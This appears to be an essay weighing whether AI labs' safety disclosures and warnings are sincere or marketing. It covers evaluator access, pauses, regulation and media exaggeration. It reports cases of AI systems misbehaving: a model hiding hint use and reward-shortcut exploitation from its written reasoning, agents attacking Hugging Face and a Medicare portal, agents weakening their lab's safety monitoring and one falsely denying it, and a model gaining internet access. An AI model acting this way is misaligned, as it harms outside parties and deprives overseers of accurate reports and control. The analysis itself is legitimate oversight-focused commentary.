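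OpenAI risked little by publishing this result. Chatbots were already widely known to invent facts, and the paper put part of the blame on benchmarks that the whole industry uses. It also made OpenAI's newer model look better than its predecessor. Fixing the problem could hurt OpenAI's business more. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in The Conversation that users would leave if ChatGPT admitted uncertainty as often as the paper implied it should.

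*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a paper Anthropic published in spring 2025, reported a weakness in the company's own model. The researchers added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a planted shortcut to a high score. It learned to use the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

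Anthropic reported that its own model concealed more than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, even though it had been showing Claude's reasoning to customers as a feature. VentureBeat ran a headline telling readers not to believe what reasoning models write. The finding also undermined developers' hopes of catching bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. But the paper supported Anthropic's image as the careful lab and its argument that AI needs more safety research, which makes it weaker evidence of selfless candour. The 25% figure still stands, and anyone could repeat the hint test on R1, which is free to download.

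OpenAI's GDPval, also from September 2025, is a benchmark of real work in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and graders compared the results without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with work rated as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. The figure for OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, was about 39%.

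By publishing GDPval results that ranked Claude above GPT-5, OpenAI gave its main rival something to advertise to business customers. It qualified the result by noting that Claude did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better on accuracy. The result also made it hard to accuse OpenAI of rigging the benchmark in its own favour. Less than three months later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 with a GDPval score of 70.9%. Whether or not OpenAI planned this, admitting the earlier defeat made the later win more believable. The benchmark also helped every lab that sells to businesses, since even the second-place score implied that AI could match an expert on roughly four tasks in ten.

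OpenAI has published cases of misbehaviour by its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. These disclosures are harder to explain as marketing. Fortune had counted 19 cases by 16 October 2026. In the best known, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Information Age reported that another agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable".

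OpenAI had less choice about disclosing those cases, because Hugging Face or the Australian government could have gone public first. It had more choice about disclosing two cases it described on 20 October, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's own safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might have been innocently persistent but that it had no satisfying explanation. A customer deciding whether to let such an agent into its systems would find this alarming, so these two disclosures come close to a real claim against interest.

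### Evaluators inside the labs

After the Hugging Face attack, the labs came under pressure to let outsiders check more than the finished product. External evaluators had often tested a model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, argued that testing at that stage could not have prevented the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment, and Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access."

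Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can instead examine the secret material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic has lent company equipment and workspace to a team of six from METR. The team can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

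OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out narrower terms than METR has at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
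|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Most tools that Anthropic's own risk team uses | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected safety tests |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can ask for redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
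| What the evaluator may disclose | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked more like contract work than an independent assessment. He welcomed the programme but argued that it fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce likewise states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

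The labs mostly do not pay these evaluators a fee. METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI gave earlier outside testers money or subsidised computing and said this support never depended on their findings. Refusing a fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator still needs the lab's permission to evaluate its models again, and OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team.

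METR's work at Anthropic is an early example of what the public learns from such arrangements. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

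METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible, since rivals want details of how a lab trains its models faster. Readers still have to trust METR for much of the result, though they know that METR looked at the evidence and could say when Anthropic had removed some.

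Earlier terms were worse for the public. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, Anthropic could have blocked the whole review, but it allowed publication without redactions. Even if every published review is honest, a veto distorts the record because readers never see the blocked reviews. There is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

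### Findings that could still disappear

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish what it finds about that model. It will give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will learn only about released models, which outsiders can already test to some extent, although a lab's newest and most capable models are usually the ones it has not released.

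What employees know but have not written down could also go unreported. Mowshowitz quotes a term that bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI's staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can reveal the refusal. Assessors approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

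Staff may also be afraid to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR's audit of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It alleged a pattern of misconduct to Fortune without giving details, and it did not link the firings to METR. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an employee who reads both accounts might decide that speaking to an evaluator is not worth the risk.

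An assessment can also be inconclusive. By 4 December, Apollo was warning that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models would act against users or whether safeguards would detect it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An inconclusive report is better for OpenAI than a bad one, and a careless reader could mistake "Apollo found no evidence" for good news. Apollo's right to explain the limits on its assessment is therefore important, because readers can better interpret a lack of findings when they know what an evaluator asked for and did not get.

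Some subjects fall outside these programmes. OpenAI's four assessors are looking at whether models misbehave and whether safeguards work, but none has the job of checking what the company knows about AI's effect on employment, a subject its economists reportedly found hard to publish on.

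## Warnings of danger read as advertising

Labs invite evaluators to look for dangers in their models, and lab leaders often warn about those dangers in public. Some critics see the warnings as a sales pitch. They argue that calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful, and that fear of AI helps the largest companies get rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow.

### Why a company might advertise danger

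The argument has four premises:

1. A warning that a model is dangerous implies that it is powerful.
2. Customers and investors pay more for powerful models.
3. Warnings lead governments to write rules, and the largest companies have the most influence over them.
4. Those rules cost small companies a larger share of their revenue.

A warning about a model's dangers suggests that the model is powerful only when the danger comes from its abilities. A model that finds more security flaws is more dangerous in the hands of attackers, but also more useful to programmers. A model that gives bad medical advice is dangerous too, but no lab would boast about it. A lab that warned mainly to advertise would therefore talk far more about superhuman hacking than about everyday mistakes.

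Investors value powerful products, but they also have to allow for the lawsuits, bans and accidents that a dangerous one might bring. A warning raises a company's value only if it impresses investors more than it worries them.

The claim about rules is much older than the AI industry. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, which people now call regulatory capture. Scott (2026) notes in *Michael Burry Makes Bold Claim About OpenAI And Anthropic* that leading technology companies have backed rules that raise barriers to newer rivals, "intentionally or not". A law requiring $20 million of safety testing a year would cost Anthropic 0.03% of its revenue at its third-quarter rate, but would cost a startup that earns $100 million 20% of its revenue.

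Lawmakers can remove most of this advantage by exempting small companies. New York's RAISE Act puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic's request for a lower computing threshold is harder to classify, because a lower threshold would cover more models from both Anthropic and its smaller competitors.

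### Why a company might keep quiet instead

Most companies play down the dangers of their products because warnings attract regulators, frighten customers and can be quoted in lawsuits. On this view, a lab that warns about its own product is acting against its commercial interests, and the simplest explanation is that its leaders are worried.

Some of the warnings also came before the people making them had a model to sell. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2016, Amodei co-wrote a paper on preventing accidents in AI systems, about five years before he helped found Anthropic. But Altman co-founded OpenAI ten months after his essay, and the lab attracted donors and researchers partly by promising to build a dangerous technology carefully, so even his early warning wasn't entirely disinterested.

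An AI company can also employ some people who warn of danger out of moral concern and others who do so for commercial reasons, and one executive can have both motives. The economist Bruce Yandle similarly observed that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays suited both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally that day.

The two explanations still lead to some different expectations:

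| Question | If the warning is mainly advertising | If the company is mainly worried |
|---|---|---|
| When does it warn? | Around launches and share sales | Whenever it learns of a danger |
| What does it give up? | Little, or only what the publicity repays | Sales, time or secrets |
| Which rules does it want? | Rules that weigh most on smaller rivals | Rules that restrict its own strongest models |
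| What does it do when warning becomes expensive? | Warns less | Keeps warning |

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company published a small version but held back the full one because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

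Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused it of hyping the model, spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing the work. In August, two graduates of Brown University released their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. A well-funded propagandist could have done the same, so withholding the model gave the public little protection by then.

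OpenAI had no products, so holding GPT-2 back cost it almost nothing in sales. It lost some goodwill among researchers, who expected a lab with "open" in its name to share its work. The publicity came at a convenient time, less than a month before OpenAI announced a for-profit arm. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is weak evidence about its motives, because a worried company and one seeking attention could have acted the same way. Either would have announced that the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI then released it in stages, watched for misuse and stopped withholding it when it found little. A worried company would have done this, but an advertiser would have had no reason to do otherwise once the headlines had appeared. The episode is better evidence about the model's danger, which turned out to be small.

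Withholding models became more profitable with the next one, GPT-3, and from then on the cautious choice was often also the commercial one. In 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 over the internet without letting anyone download it, and said this would bring in revenue and make misuse easier to stop.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company gave only a few dozen organisations, including large technology companies, access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

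Altman called this "fear-based marketing" in a podcast interview that month. As the head of Anthropic's closest competitor, he had a reason to say so whether or not it was true. But the announcement was good publicity. Anthropic told the world that it had a model too strong to sell, and it gave some of the largest potential customers access to that model.

The model's abilities were real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over its small, weakly defended test network. That didn't show it could defeat a well-protected company with staff watching for intruders. But in December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network, which was properly secured, in every completed run. The institute had switched off the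 models' safeguards, a setup error gave them extra starting access, and nobody was defending the network. Even with these advantages, the results from Altman's own company made Anthropic's warning look restrained within eight months.

Anthropic's motive therefore matters mainly for claims the institute didn't test, such as whether delaying the release prevented any attacks.

The restriction probably cost Anthropic some sales, though nobody outside the company knows how much. Its growth figures imply revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. If a general release would have raised revenue by 5% for two months, Anthropic gave up nearly $400 million. The cost could be much lower if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone, or if the publicity increased sales of its other models enough to offset much of the loss.

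The larger cost came later, after the Mythos announcement had, according to Axios, pushed the Trump administration into becoming the industry's gatekeeper. Over the next few months, officials restricted several new models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials thought it had similar abilities. If the suspension lasted three weeks and cost Anthropic a tenth of its sales in that time, the company lost about $270 million to $390 million.

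A company warned about its product, and the government then took the product off the market, as people who doubt the advertising theory would have expected. But Anthropic may not have foreseen that in April, and a loss it didn't expect isn't evidence that it was sincere. Its later behaviour is more informative. Amodei signed a public call for ways to slow AI in July and published a longer one in September, after he had learned that warnings could lead to such losses. A company that warned only for publicity would have had good reason to warn less.

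### Calling for a slowdown while preparing to sell shares

Axios reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause. The company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that, the following week, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

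Within the same two weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic both released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, found the tension "hard to miss". The timing fits the advertising theory well, but it also fits sincere concern, because researchers find new abilities to worry about just when the company has a model to launch.

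A worried lab might still keep racing. Suppose two labs each rate the outcome as 8 if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 2 and its rival gets 10. Each lab then does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer a rule that made everyone slow down. A sincere lab in this position would keep releasing models and ask governments for the rule, but so would a lab that only wanted to look responsible, so this behavior doesn't show whether a lab is sincere.

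### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wrote that each company and country faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, according to the text in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development.

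The signatories were not yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but were concerned about the technology's direction and wanted the option to pause. The Decoder found considerable disagreement among the signatories in comments on the statement's website. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

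akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved the list of signatories from that day. It had 1,134 entries, of which 267 were anonymous. Mowshowitz's post gives slightly later counts for the three largest groups and compares them with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Employer | Signatories | Approximate share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

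Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI signed more often than staff at Google. This would be expected if people signed to help their company sell shares, since Google went public long ago. But Anthropic has also attracted many people who were already worried about AI. That would produce the same ranking, and it better explains why Anthropic's staff signed at three times OpenAI's rate.

Signing carried little risk. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, so employees who signed were hardly defying their bosses. Anonymous signatories risked even less. Jacob Coxon, who also signed, gave up far more when he resigned six weeks later. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, complained that Coxon's interviews offered little hard evidence of what he had seen inside the company.

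The labs' other requests reveal more about their commercial interests than a statement that restricted nobody. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that the same labs had championed openness only days before. Willison quotes a statement Anthropic made in that summer's debate about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Anthropic denied ever having advocated a ban on them but called for action against "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Stopping distillation could keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would also protect Anthropic's sales from cheap imitations.

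People without shares in the labs also wanted a slowdown. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws published a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Politicians don't benefit from a higher valuation for Anthropic, though they do gain from drawing attention to laws they wrote.

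### Amodei's essay and Burry's reply

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed publicly the same day. The next evening the investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, asked his followers on X to consider "how self-serving" such talk was. *‘Big Short’ Maven Michael Burry Argues AI Companies Are Hyping Panic* (Griffing, 2026) reproduces his four reasons, some much stronger than others.

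Burry first claimed that there is nothing to slow down because language models are not AI and won't become AGI. This doesn't follow, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems whether or not anyone calls them AI, and a government might want to slow the development of more capable agents.

Whether a slowdown benefits incumbents, as he claims, depends on how it happens. Suppose a leading lab scores 100 on some measure of ability, a rival scores 80, and each gains 20 points a year. A freeze on all development would preserve the leader's advantage. Capping scores at 100 would let the rival catch up within a year. Requiring an expensive licence might keep new companies out. Amodei and the others were calling for a slowdown only in general terms, so readers could not yet tell whom it would help.

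Burry also argued that companies need hype before they sell shares, and summed up their pitch as "we are so awesome it could become dangerous". The labs did plan to sell shares, and they stood to benefit from sounding powerful. But their leaders had been issuing similar warnings for years, so the planned sales can explain at most why they warned more loudly in 2026.

His last reason was that the companies wanted cover for slowing growth as their share sales were delayed. He was partly right about the facts, since Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter and OpenAI moved its listing to 2027. But even the slower rate, 47% a quarter, would more than quadruple revenue in a year if it continued. Slowing growth also can't explain why Anthropic called for a pause mechanism in June, at the end of its fastest quarter of the year, though it is a more plausible motive for the September statements.

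Burry has financial interests of his own. Fortune (2025) reported that filings in November 2025 showed his fund had bought more than $1 billion in put options on Nvidia and Palantir. A put option gives the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share falls. Such filings usually list the value of the underlying shares, not the much smaller price of the options, so he probably had far less than $1 billion at risk. He then closed the fund and started a paid newsletter about the AI boom, according to Hedgeweek's *Michael Burry pivots into AI commentary with new blog*.

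Burry was still betting against AI-related shares in the summer of 2026. The Miami Herald reports that he disclosed a bet against the memory-chip maker Micron on 1 July. TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026) reports that by October he was hoping markets would "tank hard" to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from going public. He said this would benefit humanity, but it would also have benefited him if he still held those positions. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warning because of Anthropic's share sale would have to dismiss Burry's criticism for the same kind of reason.

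The September calls were also politically risky. The day after Burry's post, President Trump accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and reminded AI companies of the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them. His administration had already restricted Anthropic's models that summer, so the threat was credible.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, on behalf of other subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs argue the companies' leaders used their public statements on 12 September to agree to slow down. If rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money, much as they would if the rivals agreed to raise prices.

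Amodei had anticipated the problem and, in his essay, asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" that would let labs discuss certain safety matters. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption. A sincere company would want legal protection before discussing a slowdown with its competitors, and a company hoping to form a cartel would want it even more. The subjects the waiver covered would therefore be better evidence of motive than the request itself, since talks about containing a dangerous model need not involve prices or launch dates.

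The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). US law generally protects such requests, including the classic form of regulatory capture, in which a company seeks rules that would hurt its competitors. The suit therefore targets private coordination.

Defending the case will cost the companies money, and losing would cost far more because US antitrust law triples damages. If 20 million subscribers had each lost $1 of value a month for a year, the companies would owe $720 million. That supports the view that calling for a slowdown is risky, but Altman, Musk and Hassabis replied within hours, so they may not have considered the risk carefully.

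The lawsuit also conflicts with Burry's explanation. He thought the companies were disguising a slowdown they couldn't control, but the plaintiffs' case depends on the companies being able to go faster and choosing not to. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, agreed that AI "could kill us all", but attributed the danger to the prospect of powerful companies controlling safety through private agreements.

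Neither the lawsuit nor the agreement it alleges seems to have slowed the technology by late November. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models than the ones they were selling in early September, and Anthropic had a better one it had not released. This is evidence against the claim that the September statements amounted to a working agreement. The statements may have been empty talk, or the companies may have been sincere but waiting for one another to slow down.

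### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI did pause some of its work. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause model training. On 18 August, the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. After a research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

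OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Its third-quarter revenue and adjusted loss imply spending of about $21 billion, or $227 million a day, which comes to $2.5 billion over eleven days. If a fifth of that was for work that stopped, and the computers sat idle, the pause wasted roughly $500 million. If OpenAI used the computers to serve customers or train smaller models, it wasted less. It also lost up to eleven days to its rivals, which is harder to price.

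The pause cost half a billion dollars, which is only 0.04% of the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking that autumn. If the pause made investors value the company even slightly more highly, it paid for itself, so the cost doesn't rule out a commercial motive. An employee who gives up most of their savings sends a much stronger signal than a giant company that gives up half a billion dollars.

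OpenAI also had a commercial reason to pause. Its agents had already broken into other companies, and another escape could have brought lawsuits, criminal investigations and the loss of business customers. A company that cared only about profit would also have repaired its containment before continuing. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI took the escapes seriously, but they don't show whether it was worried about humanity or about its own liability.

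### The proposed limits on superintelligence

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that frontier labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. Labs could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but each lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing the next limit. They favoured perplexity as the measure, and said the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

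Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. As it stands, the proposal requires very little of OpenAI. The company could support limits in November, pass several milestones in the spring and still say it had not reached the first limit. OpenAI also made the commitment conditional on other labs, so one lab's refusal could release them all.

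The vagueness fits a company that wanted credit for restraint without the expense, but there are also honest reasons for it. A limit OpenAI chose alone would look self-serving, and the labs are unlikely to agree on a limit if one of them announces it first. The subscribers' lawsuit also gave OpenAI's lawyers a reason to avoid anything that looked like a private deal among competitors to stop at a particular number.

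OpenAI could make the commitment more convincing without waiting for its rivals. It could set a limit just above its strongest current model, give an outside evaluator access to check the measurement, and promise not to train past that limit until the evaluator had confirmed that its safeguards worked. That promise would hold back a company that planned to keep going regardless. A sincere company might still refuse to make it alone, for fear that a less careful lab would take the lead.

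## How news coverage passes on or alters company claims

Few people read a lab's papers or even its blog posts. Most people hear about AI progress from headlines and social media, several steps away from the people who did the work. A claim can grow stronger at each step without anyone lying.

### From paper to headline

A research paper usually describes the conditions of a test and how often the model failed. The company's post about the paper leads with the best result. Reporters may hear about the result at a briefing before they can read the paper. Editors have about a dozen words for a headline, and many people share the headline without opening the story.

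In 2019, OpenAI released a video of a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. A critic writing in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, pointed out that viewers couldn't easily tell that the cube contained Bluetooth sensors, or that the hand solved at best 20% of fully scrambled cubes. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had not "explicitly" programmed the machine to solve the puzzle. It later printed a correction, because the research was about handling the cube, not working out the moves. The critic suspected that far fewer people read the correction than the story.

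Reporters at a press briefing may be unable to check a company's claim. In September 2026, OpenAI told reporters on a call that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but it had not yet published the proof, according to The Next Web. The first stories therefore had to rely on the company's word. Two mathematicians working on related problems, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had already posted proofs that anyone could check by computer. OpenAI's claim was true, and the company has since released a formal proof of its own.

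Headlines can also distort a story. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a famous hypothesis in computer science, and released 377 mathematical results. One site covered the news under the headline *OpenAI Says Exponential Time Hypothesis Falls to 377 Math Results* (Hunt, 2026). A reader would think it took 377 results to disprove the hypothesis.

### Where exaggeration starts

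Researchers have measured how news coverage passes on or alters claims most carefully in health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities, all issued in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. A press release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the article, for example by turning "drinking wine is associated with cancer" into "drinking wine increases cancer risk". *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015.

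| Exaggeration | Year of press releases | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation presented as cause | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal results applied to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |
| Stronger advice to readers | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
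| | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |

News stories mostly repeated exaggeration that was already in the press release. In the 2011 sample, about 70% of the stories that overstated a cause came from a press release that had done the same. The link between exaggerated advice in press releases and in news stories disappeared in the second study, perhaps because the scoring was too crude. It would have counted a press officer's sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate as exaggeration.

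These are correlations too. Press officers and reporters may be inclined to exaggerate the same findings, in which case a more careful press release would help less than the table implies. But when the release was accurate, reporters overstated cause and effect less than a fifth of the time, so they seem to add little exaggeration of their own.

Exaggeration did not clearly attract more coverage. In 2011, 57% of press releases that overstated a causal claim led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of those that did not, a difference that could easily be chance. In the later sample, the figures were 57% and 56%. The question remains open, because Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study of 129 press releases in which exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Caveats did not appear to reduce coverage. In the first study, 69% of releases that qualified a causal claim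 were covered, compared with 51% of those that did not, though few releases contained any caveats. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), from the same research group, reports broadly similar results for press releases from journals.

A frontier lab should have even less need to exaggerate than a university does, because it can expect coverage of almost anything it announces. But its employees often own shares and so may gain from exaggeration, and many of its announcements have no journal article for reporters to check them against. The health figures are therefore more useful for deciding where to look for exaggeration in AI news than for estimating how much to expect.

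For the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream UK outlets in 2018, before ChatGPT's release. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Industry also supplied more of the sources than any other group. The researchers concluded that coverage often amplified "self-interested assertions" about AI's value.

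A focus on industry isn't a distortion by itself, since companies make most AI products and readers want to know about them. It matters more whether reporters ask anyone outside the company if the product works. Even then, an academic they ask may also work for an AI company. LeCun, for example, was a professor at New York University while he worked at Meta. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a follow-up by Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), examined the academics who appear in AI news.

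### Ten problems that were already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems when he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, people at OpenAI used GPT-5 to search for solutions to the open ones.

The first public claim was accurate. On 12 October, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck wrote that GPT-5 was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" Erdős problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025). The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had done the same for ten problems "listed as open", which was also accurate, but readers had to know what the listing meant to understand it. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into the claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!)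 previously unsolved Erdős problems".

Weil's version was false because of two words, "previously unsolved". "Found" was true in the sense that GPT-5 had found the papers, but most readers would have taken it to mean that GPT-5 had worked out the answers. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", and that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing". Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised, as Nusca (2025) recounts in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

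The wording of the correction also changed between reports. The Decoder quoted Bloom as calling the claim a "misinterpretation", which sounds like an honest error, while eWeek and Nusca both reported the word as "misrepresentation", which puts more of the blame on the speaker.

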